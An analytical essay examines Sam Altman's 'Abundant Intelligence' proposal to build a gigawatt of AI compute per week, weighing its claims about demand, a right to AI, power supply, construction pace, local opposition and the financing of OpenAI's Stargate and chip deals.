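# Sam Altman's "Abundant Intelligence": the proposal to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week

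## What the post says, and its case for access to AI as a right

"Abundant Intelligence" is a short post that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, published on his personal blog on 23 September 2025. Altman announces the aim of building "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week", and suggests that people may come to regard access to AI as a human right. OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had just announced plans for 10 gigawatts of data centres. On the day of the post, OpenAI also presented five new sites for Stargate, the data-centre venture it had launched that January with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*).

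### Compute, and why the industry counts it in gigawatts

Compute is the industry's word for the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Training creates or improves a model, and inference is running the finished model for users. Altman explained the difference at an investors' summit in March 2026, in remarks available in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. During training, he said, a huge number of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) process data for weeks or months to produce a file of numbers. During inference, a user puts a question to that file. He compared training to the 22 years a person spends getting an education, and inference to the second an adult then needs to solve a physics problem.

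How much training compute a company needs depends on how much better it wants its next model to be. The need for inference compute grows with the number of users and how long the model works on each request. Agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, use far more inference compute than a chatbot answering a single question.

A gigawatt is a billion watts of electric power. *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (Goldman, 2025) notes that the Hoover Dam produces about two gigawatts at full capacity. Altman told Goldman that companies at OpenAI's scale no longer count GPUs and instead count the electricity they all draw. This makes sense because chips differ between generations and the power supply limits how many can run at once. But a data centre's power draw is a poor measure of its useful output. At the March summit, Altman estimated that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard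 problem had fallen about 1,000-fold between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and its then latest, GPT-5.4. He thought this had taken 16 months but said he might have the timeline a little wrong. If anything like that rate continues, ten gigawatts will produce far more useful output in 2030 than in 2025.

### The post, claim by claim

Altman starts with the growth in the use of AI, which he calls "astonishing" and expects to become even more so. He gives no figures in the post, but he told reporters the same day at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, that everything OpenAI was building would still not meet the demand for ChatGPT alone. His premise about demand has held up. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, counted more than a billion active users and over two million businesses.

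Altman then predicts that economic growth will depend heavily on how widely people can use AI. He describes such access as "maybe eventually something we consider a fundamental human right". He states the economic prediction without qualification, and it is consistent with his remark that week, quoted by Fortune (2025), that compute infrastructure would be the basis of the future economy. He hedges the prediction about rights with "maybe" and "eventually", and the words "we consider" make it a forecast of what people will come to believe. He does not assert that anyone has such a right now, or argue for one.

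Altman uses an example to argue for building. If AI stays on its expected path, ten gigawatts of compute would "maybe" let it work out how to cure cancer, or how to provide tailored tutoring to every student on earth. With too little compute, someone would have to choose between them. Altman writes that nobody wants to make that choice, "so let's go build".

Altman then proposes a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He calls the execution "extremely difficult" and expects it to take years and to need innovation in chips, power, construction and robotics. He does not explain what sort of factory he means, but when Goldman compared Abilene with the Hoover Dam, Altman said he had been thinking about airplane factories as an analogy. This suggests a production line for data centres instead of one-off building projects. Three months before the post, in *The Gentle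 Singularity*, Altman (2025) had described robots that build robots and, "in some sense", data centres that build other data centres. He was still describing the idea in the future tense in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports him calling self-replicating data centres "within grasp", with AI-controlled robots running chip factories and making turbines or solar panels. Pressed on permits and parts, he said robots could make more of the parts, which would solve the shortage "over a long period of time".

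Altman also wants to build much of this in the United States, because other countries build chip plants and power stations faster. He closes by promising to explain the financing later in the year, and adds that more compute is "the literal key to increasing revenue".

Altman gives no date for reaching a gigawatt a week and no cost. He also writes nothing about safety, which is odd because in *The Gentle Singularity* he had suggested first solving alignment, meaning a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The September post covers only the second step. The post is under 400 words, so the omission is not good evidence that he changed his mind, but a reader who first met the plan there would not learn that he had recently suggested solving alignment first.

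Altman gave OpenAI's employees a target date and a cost in a Slack note on the day of the post. The journalist Alex Heath revealed the note in his newsletter, Sources, and Goldman quotes it. Altman wrote that the "audacious long-term goal" was 250 gigawatts by 2033, and that "doing this right will cost trillions". OpenAI had started 2025 with around 230 megawatts (0.23 gigawatts) and was on track to end it with more than 2 gigawatts in operation. Altman thought the pace could reach "something like a gigawatt per week" in several years.

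The two targets are compatible only if the factory comes soon. At a gigawatt a week, or 52 a year, going from 2 gigawatts to 250 would take almost five years. To reach 250 by the end of 2033, OpenAI would have to be building at that rate by about the spring of 2029, or build faster later. Commentators immediately doubted the 250-gigawatt target. Denning (2025), in *Altman’s AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*, and The Information, in *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*, both put it at roughly a third of peak demand on the US grid. The Information later judged the target unlikely without quick breakthroughs in nuclear fusion or servers in space.

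The near-term forecast was much more accurate. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put OpenAI's compute at about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, just under what Altman had told staff. But her figure for 2024 is 0.6 gigawatts, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's 230 megawatts at the start of 2025, though the two figures may cover different things. The gap matters for extrapolation, because OpenAI's compute grew about threefold in 2025 from her baseline and about eightfold from his.

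### Cancer or tutoring

The post's moral argument rests mostly on the example of cancer and tutoring. That example depends on four separate claims: that ten gigawatts would be about enough for either goal, that a lack of compute is holding both back, that new compute would go to them, and that building more would mean no one has to choose between them.

Altman does not explain how he arrived at ten gigawatts, but his own numbers allow a rough check of the tutoring half of the claim. In *The Gentle Singularity* he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Ten gigawatts running for a day deliver 240 billion watt-hours, enough for about 700 billion such queries, or 700 a day for each of a billion students. A tutor that talks, watches a pupil work and reasons at length would use much more than an average query in 2025, and a real system has to be large enough for its busiest hour. Even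 so, text tutoring for every student looks possible on a good deal less than ten gigawatts. The obstacle is more likely to be a lack of skills, confidence and a place for AI in school curricula, all of which OpenAI's own policy chief lists alongside data centres when he writes about access.

The choice is also less stark than it sounds because a gigawatt is a rate, and a data centre can be reused when a task is finished. If ten gigawatts of compute were enough to find a cure for cancer, the same machines could be used for tutoring the next day. Scarcity would delay one goal rather than force us to give it up, though delay is serious when people are dying of the disease.

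For cancer, it is harder to tell whether a shortage of compute is what slows progress. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and the protein it acts on, but the drug still had to go into trials in patients. Trials take time because researchers have to give people the drug and see what happens to them, and extra chips do little to shorten that. Compute could still help by supplying better candidates, so that fewer long trials fail, and more candidates to test side by side. Altman claims only that AI might "figure out how to" cure cancer. If that means finding the knowledge needed for a cure, the claim is easier to defend, but patients would still wait years longer for the medicine.

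The post does not reserve any of the new compute for cancer research or tutoring. At the March summit Altman described a business that sells intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water, for buyers to use as they like, and he said that "central planning decisions" about what to do with limited compute almost always go badly. Friar similarly lists user growth, enterprise commitments, consumption by developers, utilisation and revenue as the factors OpenAI considers when it decides to add capacity. Under such a system, drug companies and schools bid for capacity along with everyone who wants software written or contracts reviewed, and nobody at OpenAI chooses between cancer and tutoring. Students can use the free version of ChatGPT, and cancer researchers often have budgets. But the example supports more compute for whatever people will pay for, which will include some tutoring and medicine.

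Altman answers doubts about the need for more computing capacity by arguing that demand keeps outrunning supply. According to 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, a Chinese account of an interview he gave at Stanford in mid-2026, he compared AI with energy, saying that people use more of it if the price falls tenfold. He said one person might soon keep ten or a hundred agents running, and new hardware would be fully used as fast as it arrived. He expected the shortage to last, in some sense, for as long as AI keeps improving. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines raised coal consumption. Friar's figures are consistent with it, since OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025 while its compute grew 9.5-fold. However, a company that buys capacity because it expects customers would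 show the same pattern.

I suspect this reply proves too much.

If demand absorbs every new gigawatt, the need to choose remains at a larger scale, and price still determines who gets what. Altman told the March summit that he wanted OpenAI to stop "always being capacity constrained", but by his Stanford account no amount of building would achieve that. Efficiency helps somewhat. Friar reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, and that one of its own models had helped reduce the cost of serving users by 20 percent. Her emphasis also differs considerably from that of the 2025 post. She wrote that AI infrastructure "is not valuable because it is large" and that the objective is the right capacity "against credible demand".

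### From a slice of compute to a right to AI

The idea that everyone should have some AI predates the post. In May 2024, on the All-In podcast, Altman wondered whether the future might hold "Universal Basic Compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a model that did not exist, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying that each person would "own part of" the productivity. The post also mentions cancer research, but in the 2024 version each owner of a slice would decide whether to support it.

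By September 2024 Altman had dropped the idea of a slice. His essay "The Intelligence Age", quoted in the blog post *Sam Altman’s The Intelligence Age* (2024), imagined virtual tutors for every child. It also warned, as quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), that without enough infrastructure AI would become a resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. His remedy was to drive down the cost of compute until it was abundant. The 2025 post leaves out this argument that scarce AI goes to the rich or to whoever the planners favour, and that abundance avoids both outcomes. The argument is a reasonable one for abundance, but it does not need a right to AI and fits poorly with one, since a right matters most when there is too little to go round and someone has to be given priority.

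The word "right" came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy. His essay *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025), published four weeks before Altman's post, compares AI to electricity and clean water and argues that no one should be "locked out of modern life" for want of money. An infrastructure blueprint that OpenAI (2025) published that September cites the essay. In April 2026, the right to AI became one of twenty proposals in OpenAI's paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, proposes in one line to treat access as essential infrastructure, through affordable, widespread availability and training. According to Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, the full paper likens access to literacy, electricity and the internet, and names workers, small businesses, schools, libraries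 and underserved communities. OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "early and exploratory".

In the usual legal analysis, from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, a person has a claim-right only if somebody else has a matching duty. Lehane uses the word "duty" once, when arguing that governments must adopt AI in their own work. He also asks them to open their data sets, speed up planning for power stations and data centres, and rewrite procurement rules. OpenAI's contribution is its free tier, which he describes as deliberate and part of a commitment. He does not say whom a person without access could hold responsible, or what that person could demand.

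Lehane's baseline is modest. He excludes "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems" and asks that useful, free tools be widely available and keep getting better, without setting a quantity. By the earlier arithmetic, one gigawatt would cover about 70 average queries a day for a billion people, at 2025 energy use and excluding training. Guaranteeing that much access would not come close to requiring a new gigawatt every week. The case for the factory has to rest on agents, paying customers and the training of better models, and a right to access adds little to it.

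A right to a service also differs from a share in compute. Under universal basic compute, the owner of a slice could sell it, and it would fetch more if compute were scarce. A user with a right to a service has nothing to sell, and the provider picks the model, the usage limits and whatever appears beside the answers. If Altman succeeded in making compute nearly free, a slice would lose its resale value, but a user of the service would be no worse off. In the 2026 paper, OpenAI separates the two ideas. The right to AI covers access, and a Public Wealth Fund would give citizens a financial stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would hold investments, so neither proposal includes the power to direct compute, which Altman had once imagined giving to everyone.

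### A seller's case for a right to its product

The obvious objection is that OpenAI sells the thing it wants people to have a right to. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, calls OpenAI's paper marketing copy in the form of policy. He notes that its section on the right to AI moves from schools and libraries that lack access to a call for faster energy construction, with investment credits and subsidies. He argues that the communities OpenAI invokes bear the most direct burdens of data centres and power plants. On this reading, the right works as a claim on public money that would go to OpenAI.

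Salvaggio's best evidence is OpenAI's record on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models. It would have required outside audits and incident reports, both of which OpenAI now proposes in some form. It also included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups, which was about as close as any legislature had come to a public supply of compute. OpenAI opposed the bill and, Salvaggio writes, lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom for the veto that killed it. He allows that the company may have objected to a state making such rules, or to the details. That is plausible, since the bill was mostly about safety and OpenAI could have opposed it without being hostile to public compute. Still, its opposition shows that it did not value the cluster enough to accept the rest of the bill. A second essay at Tech Policy Press contrasts the paper's language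 about democratising access with the company's lobbying in Brussels and Washington.

Others were less dismissive. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that OpenAI is "the most interested party" in the debate but that this was no reason to ignore the document. Self-interest alone does not make a proposal wrong, and companies that sold electricity also gained when governments decided that everyone should have it. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, thought most of the ideas were sound but old, and saw the problem as the gap between naming solutions and building mechanisms for them. Feliz's criticism fits the right to AI well.

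OpenAI answers the charge in Lehane's essay. He writes that most of OpenAI's users already pay nothing, and that people should be free to choose among AI products, switch easily and take their data and preferences with them. Portability would make it harder for OpenAI to keep users, because they could leave with years of accumulated context. It would also help OpenAI against the larger platforms that Lehane accuses of favouring their own products. The free tier is weaker evidence, since OpenAI sets its terms and can change them. In the May 2024 interview, Altman described free ChatGPT as something the company ran without advertisements and did not try to make money on. By January 2026, Friar was describing a free tier supported by advertising and commerce.

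## What building a gigawatt a week would take

Altman's post doesn't estimate how much electricity the infrastructure would use. Running at full load for all 8,760 hours in a year, the factory's yearly output of 52 gigawatts would use about 456 terawatt-hours annually (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). American power stations generate somewhat more than 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so each year's output from the factory would need roughly another tenth of the country's present electricity generation.

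The same 52 gigawatts are about 4 percent of the country's generating capacity, which OpenAI's infrastructure blueprint, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), puts at 1,251 gigawatts. They are a larger share of average output, about a tenth, because power stations spend much of the year below their maximum and deliver only about 500 gigawatts on average. The tenth is the fairer figure because data centres draw power day and night. It is still a little high as a forecast for the United States, since Altman wants to build "a lot of this" there, not all of it, and few data centres run at full load all the time.

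### Capacity factors

To supply one gigawatt around the clock, a power company has to build more than one gigawatt of plant. How much more depends on the capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant delivers over a year. These are rough calculations from typical US values:

| Source | Capacity factor | Plant for 1 GW of average output | Plant for 52 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 25% | 4 GW, plus storage | 208 GW |
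| Gas (combined cycle) | 60% | 1.7 GW | 87 GW |
| Nuclear | 90% | 1.1 GW | 58 GW |

Solar farms lose output at night, under cloud and in winter. Gas plants run at a middling share of their maximum output, mainly because their operators turn them down when other power is cheaper. A gas plant that served only a data centre could run much closer to its maximum, but would need spare turbines to cover repairs.

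The United States added about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and developers planned considerably more for 2026. Most of the new capacity was solar panels and batteries, so it supplies far less than the 52 gigawatts a year the factory would need. Batteries generate no power, and 50 gigawatts of solar panels deliver about 12 gigawatts on average. The new plants also have to replace old ones and serve other customers. China's additions show that faster building is physically possible, but the United States would have to build several times as much for this one customer as it now builds for all customers combined.

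### Where the rate leads

To reach Altman's internal target of 250 gigawatts by the end of 2033, OpenAI would have to add an average of 31 gigawatts a year, or 0.6 a week, to the 2 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. Steady growth of 83 percent a year would also reach the target. Although that is slower than the threefold growth OpenAI achieved in 2025, it would require adding about 113 gigawatts in 2033 alone, or more than two a week.

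Chips also wear out or stop being worth the electricity they use. If they last five years, a fleet growing by 52 gigawatts a year would level off at about 260 gigawatts, because from the sixth year all new chips would replace old ones. Altman's two targets, a gigawatt a week and 250 gigawatts of capacity, are therefore nearly equivalent. At full load, a 250-gigawatt fleet would use about 2,200 terawatt-hours a year, half of what the United States now generates. Once the fleet stopped growing, demand for new power stations would ease, because replacement chips can use the existing buildings and grid connections.

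### How fast OpenAI has been building

OpenAI and its partners have so far added capacity at about a fortieth of the proposed rate. The company's capacity grew by 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, or 0.025 gigawatts a week, according to Friar's figures as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. No comparable total for late 2026 appears to be public, so the best evidence for this year comes from individual sites.

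The research group Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows the first Stargate campus building by building, counting IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, without cooling and other overheads. The first building was running by late September 2025 with 103 megawatts. The campus reached 206 megawatts in December and 412 in May 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on 10 September that it had delivered 618. Epoch estimates that the last two buildings brought the total to 824 megawatts around 1 November, though Oracle had given no date for them. Over those 57 weeks, the campus added about 0.013 gigawatts of IT power a week, or 0.018 counting all the power it draws.

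The Abilene campus took 29 months from the first land clearing to its estimated completion, and it draws about 1.2 gigawatts at full size. Building a gigawatt a week with campuses of that size, at that pace, would mean finishing one about every eight days and having about a hundred under construction at any time.

OpenAI's other large Texas site was further behind. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* shows no IT power online there in July 2026, with 1,400 megawatts to come.

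Some of the slowness is particular to Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) found that the third and fourth buildings, due in March 2026 according to their permits, were still not online in June, though Epoch thinks they started in late May. Amazon began a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, for OpenAI's rival Anthropic at around the same time as Abilene, and it passed a gigawatt in March 2026, according to Cleanview's satellite analysis. Even so, it took nine months to go from 500 megawatts to a gigawatt, or about 0.013 gigawatts a week. If the faster builder adds capacity to one campus at that speed, building a gigawatt a week would mostly require working on a great many sites at once.

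OpenAI has been signing agreements for capacity much faster than it has been bringing capacity into operation. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI said it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, with more than 3 gigawatts added in 90 days. That is about 0.23 gigawatts a week, roughly nine times the rate at which its operating capacity grew in 2025. "Secured" here means that agreements were in place, and most of this capacity did not yet exist.

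### The bottlenecks

The factory would first need chips. A year's output would equal about 43 campuses the size of Abilene, and Epoch credits Abilene with the computing power of a million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry usually uses as a unit of comparison. Memory chips are also in short supply. In an October 2026 podcast interview, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Altman why high prices for chips and memory had not led to more supply. "I think the invisible hand is failing right now," Altman replied, according to Constantin. He said memory makers remember almost going bankrupt from building too many factories. Their caution is hard to call a market failure, since they would bear much of the loss if AI companies ordered less than forecast.

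Power equipment is the next constraint. OpenAI's blueprint lists gas turbines, large transformers, switchgear, backup generators, batteries and electrical steel as increasingly scarce, with delivery times "measured in years, not months". OpenAI asks the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can move chosen buyers to the front of the queue. Until manufacturers expand, giving some buyers priority makes others wait longer. According to Huxiu's *模型负责上天，三个“野心家”负责把AI落地* (2026), Elon Musk traced turbine delays to blades cast from heat-resistant alloys, and SpaceX is building a foundry in Texas that it expects to bring turbine deliveries forward by 18 months.

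A finished data centre also needs a connection to the grid. Huxiu puts data-centre connection requests in the Midwest and other US regions at more than 700 gigawatts, which exceeds the combined average output of all US power stations. Developers often apply in several places for one project, so the real demand is smaller, but the queue is still long. Huxiu reports that even Texas has paused new connections. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a review from April 2026, found that at least three of seven US sites would burn natural gas on site to avoid such queues. Epoch expects this to save time but raise costs.

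Grid delays may already have stopped one OpenAI expansion. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to about 2 gigawatts. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* cites a Bloomberg report that attributed the decision to power delays and financing, and also mentions revised demand forecasts. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so another company was willing to accept the wait or the price.

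Permits and labour are the next requirements. OpenAI backs the SPEED Act, a bipartisan bill to shorten federal reviews, and has worked with national laboratories on using AI to process permits. Federal law governs only part of the process, because local officials control land use and state regulators oversee utilities. OpenAI says the Abilene campus supports thousands of jobs. A hundred such campuses at once would need at least a few hundred thousand workers, many of them in trades that take years to learn. OpenAI is working with the building unions to train more workers.

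### Robots that build data centres

Altman hopes to get past these limits with self-replicating data centres, and OpenAI will direct its robotics programme at building them. He told Collison that the idea gets far less attention than AI that does AI research.

The attraction of using robots is compound growth. Going from 0.025 gigawatts a week to one is a fortyfold increase, or a little over five doublings. If robots let the whole supply chain double its output every year, OpenAI could reach a gigawatt a week in five or six years. However, the slowest step sets the doubling time, and a turbine factory built by robots would still need land, a permit, a grid connection and castings.

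Collison's objection that permits and parts hold up data centres more than labour does is a good one, because robots most obviously replace workers. Altman's reported answer, that robots could make the parts, addresses the parts shortage but not permits. Turbine blades are scarce partly because foundries are short of skilled labour and machinery, and robots could relieve that shortage. They could also make memory plants cheaper, so that the owners would lose less in a glut. But if robots made building cheaper, the same planning offices would have more projects to review. Altman expects even the parts shortage to ease slowly, so robots are a weak basis for a target seven years away.

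### Gas, clean power and water

When OpenAI announced its plans in September 2025, *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025) compared 17 gigawatts of projects with the combined power demand of New York City on a summer night (10 gigawatts) and San Diego in a record heat wave (just over five). At a gigawatt a week, OpenAI would add the equivalent of New York's summer-night demand every ten weeks.

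Altman favours nuclear power and has backed both fission and fusion companies. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Roytburg that less than a gigawatt of new nuclear power could reach the grid before 2030, so "the numbers just don't match up". He expected wind, solar, gas and storage to meet most of the demand, and doubted that technology companies could keep their clean-energy promises. Fengqi You, an energy-systems engineer at Cornell, saw little spare capacity of any kind in the short term.

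Chien has been right about gas so far. Abilene runs on a mix of on-site gas and grid power that includes local wind, and the campus that OpenAI has agreed to lease in Ohio will need new gas plants as it grows. There are exceptions, such as a site in Milam County, Texas, where OpenAI says in *Stargate Community* that its partner SB Energy will build new generation and storage to supply most of the power. If efficient gas plants powered everything the factory produced in a year, they would emit about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually, nearly 4 percent of present US energy emissions. Each further year of building on gas would add the same amount to annual emissions.

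OpenAI has a better answer on water. Abilene's cooling system circulates the same water through sealed pipes. OpenAI says that filling it takes about two Olympic swimming pools of water per building, and that the whole campus should then use about as much each year as four average households. Epoch found closed-loop cooling planned for at least six of the seven sites. The campaign group Food & Water Watch still lists water among its reasons for a national moratorium in *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to "Keep People First"* (2026), along with household bills, fossil fuels, farmland and noise. The water objection looks weak for these campuses, at least on site. Many power stations also use water, and sealed systems generally need more electricity than evaporative ones, so saving water on site shifts some of the burden to the power supply.

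### The Georgia campus

Most Stargate campuses belong to partners, but in July 2026 OpenAI announced one that it is designing and developing itself. The campus, Project Camellia, is planned as four buildings on 1,400 acres in Effingham County, Georgia. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says that the utility Georgia Power will supply 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032. The proposed factory would build that much capacity in just over three weeks.

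OpenAI promises that the project will not raise residents' rates, and that the company will pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure. It offers $80 million in community benefits and a public annual audit. It also says that state rules forbid passing its costs to existing customers.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy doubt that the rules are enough. NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power* reports that the three groups asked the state regulator to reject the contract unless it protects ratepayers and is fully public. They object that earlier agreements came out heavily redacted and that the regulator has discretion over enforcing its own rule. In their letter (NRDC, 2026), they point out that Georgia Power's parent company told investors its minimum bill was designed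 to recover all the costs that large customers bring. They want that assurance in enforceable terms, which seems fair because both sides say they want the same outcome. The danger is that Georgia Power builds for 3.2 gigawatts and OpenAI then takes less, or takes it late.

OpenAI addressed part of this on 5 November 2026 with a set of national commitments. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, lists "financial assurances" to protect other customers if a project is delayed or cancelled, and an end to non-disclosure agreements with local officials, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets. OpenAI also asked legislators to make developers pay their own electricity costs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), OpenAI's own pledge to cover power costs applies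 to future campuses that it owns and operates, but not to those that partners own. OpenAI's broader promise from January to pay for the power and grid upgrades its data centres need still stands.

OpenAI also offers to use less power when the grid is short. In Georgia, the utility may cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts at times of high demand, a little under a third of the total. Utilities build for the busiest hours of the year, so they can avoid building some plants if a large customer uses less power in those hours. Training runs are fairly easy to pause, but OpenAI would have to turn users away to pause inference. These cuts lower peak demand but barely reduce the 456 terawatt-hours of annual use.

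### Voters and the 2027 plans

The November pledges came two days after the midterm elections. Deutscher reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data-centre construction. Voters also approved dozens of local measures to limit such projects. In July, Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) had described resistance from across the political spectrum. Altman said in October, in an interview published by Cheeky Pint as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), that his industry had not done "a great job" of explaining why AI's potential downsides were worth it.

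Candidates who favoured data centre moratoriums or stricter conditions won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has some of its largest projects. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives met the day after the vote to discuss revising the company's capacity expectations for 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), which relays the story, says the Journal relied on one person familiar with the talks and that OpenAI had announced no cuts, delays or cancellations.

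Friar told CNBC on 6 November that OpenAI would keep investing to meet demand and keep building relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Her statement is consistent with the Journal's report, because a company can continue with its sites and still expect less from them next year. New restrictions would probably have more effect after 2027. The first phase of the Georgia campus is due to open in 2028, and the sites that would have to follow it at one a week have yet to go before a planning board.

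## The Stargate deals and how the buildout is paid for

Altman ended his post by promising to explain later in 2025 how OpenAI would finance the buildout. OpenAI had already announced several very large deals, and it announced two more in October. Under most of the site deals, other companies build and own the data centres, largely with borrowed money, and OpenAI pays to use them.

| Deal | Who builds and owns | Who pays | Who loses if OpenAI cannot pay | Does it bind? |
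|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025: up to $500 billion, 10 GW | Oracle, SoftBank and developers, depending on the site | The partners and their lenders; OpenAI pays for use | The partners and their lenders | The total is a plan; contracts for single sites bind |
| Nvidia, 22 September: at least 10 GW of chips, up to $100 billion for OpenAI | Nvidia makes the chips; OpenAI or its suppliers use them | OpenAI or its suppliers, with Nvidia's investment helping | Nvidia, as a shareholder | No, it is a letter of intent |
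| Five more Stargate sites, 23 September: nearly 7 GW planned in all | Oracle and developers at three, SoftBank companies at two | As for Stargate | As for Stargate | As for Stargate |
| AMD, October: up to 6 GW of chips | AMD makes the chips | OpenAI or its suppliers | AMD, through lost sales | Yes, but AMD hands over shares only in stages |
| Broadcom, October: 10 GW of chips | Broadcom makes chips that OpenAI designs | OpenAI or its suppliers | Broadcom, through lost sales | The companies announced a term sheet, an outline of a contract |

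The partners had only a small part of the $500 billion planned for Stargate. The Information reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX $7 billion each, for a total of $52 billion. Most of the rest was to come from lenders and other investors. At Abilene, developers including Crusoe and Blue Owl used a loan from JPMorgan to construct the buildings. Oracle leases them, installs its own chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the developers rent.

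The AMD deal instead gives OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to about a tenth of AMD at a fixed price of one cent a share. OpenAI earns them as it deploys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. In effect, AMD's shareholders are giving OpenAI a discount, because OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for the chips.

Adding the chip deals to the site deals is a mistake, because a gigawatt of Nvidia chips in a Stargate building can count toward both Nvidia's total and Stargate's. The three chip deals total 26 gigawatts and the Stargate plan totals 10, but some of those chips may go into the Stargate sites.

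### What became of them in 2026

Under its letter with OpenAI, Nvidia would invest in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia warned in its next quarterly report that the investment might not go ahead, according to ForkLog. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had privately stressed that it was nonbinding and criticised a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business. Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense", according to Fortune (2026).

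Nvidia then put $30 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, alongside $30 billion from SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*). According to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*, Amazon's share consists of $15 billion upfront and $35 billion that depends on milestones such as a stock-market listing or technical progress. In March, Huang said that investing the full $100 billion in OpenAI was "probably not in the cards" because the company planned to go public (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment*, 2026).

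OpenAI plans to use more Nvidia hardware than the letter described, with less than a third of the investment it proposed. Along with the $30 billion, OpenAI secured 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference and 2 for training, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion in New Funding to Fuel Global AI Scaling*. By August, Huang was putting OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute (State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026)).

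Oracle's investors also worried about how the company would pay for its side of the deal. In November 2026 Oracle announced that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, after it raised about $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the package includes vendor financing, in which suppliers help a customer buy what they sell.

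### The cost of a gigawatt

On a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts for $1.4 trillion, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. According to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025), this included the announced deals with Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Oracle. Not all of the total was firmly committed, because it included a letter of intent.

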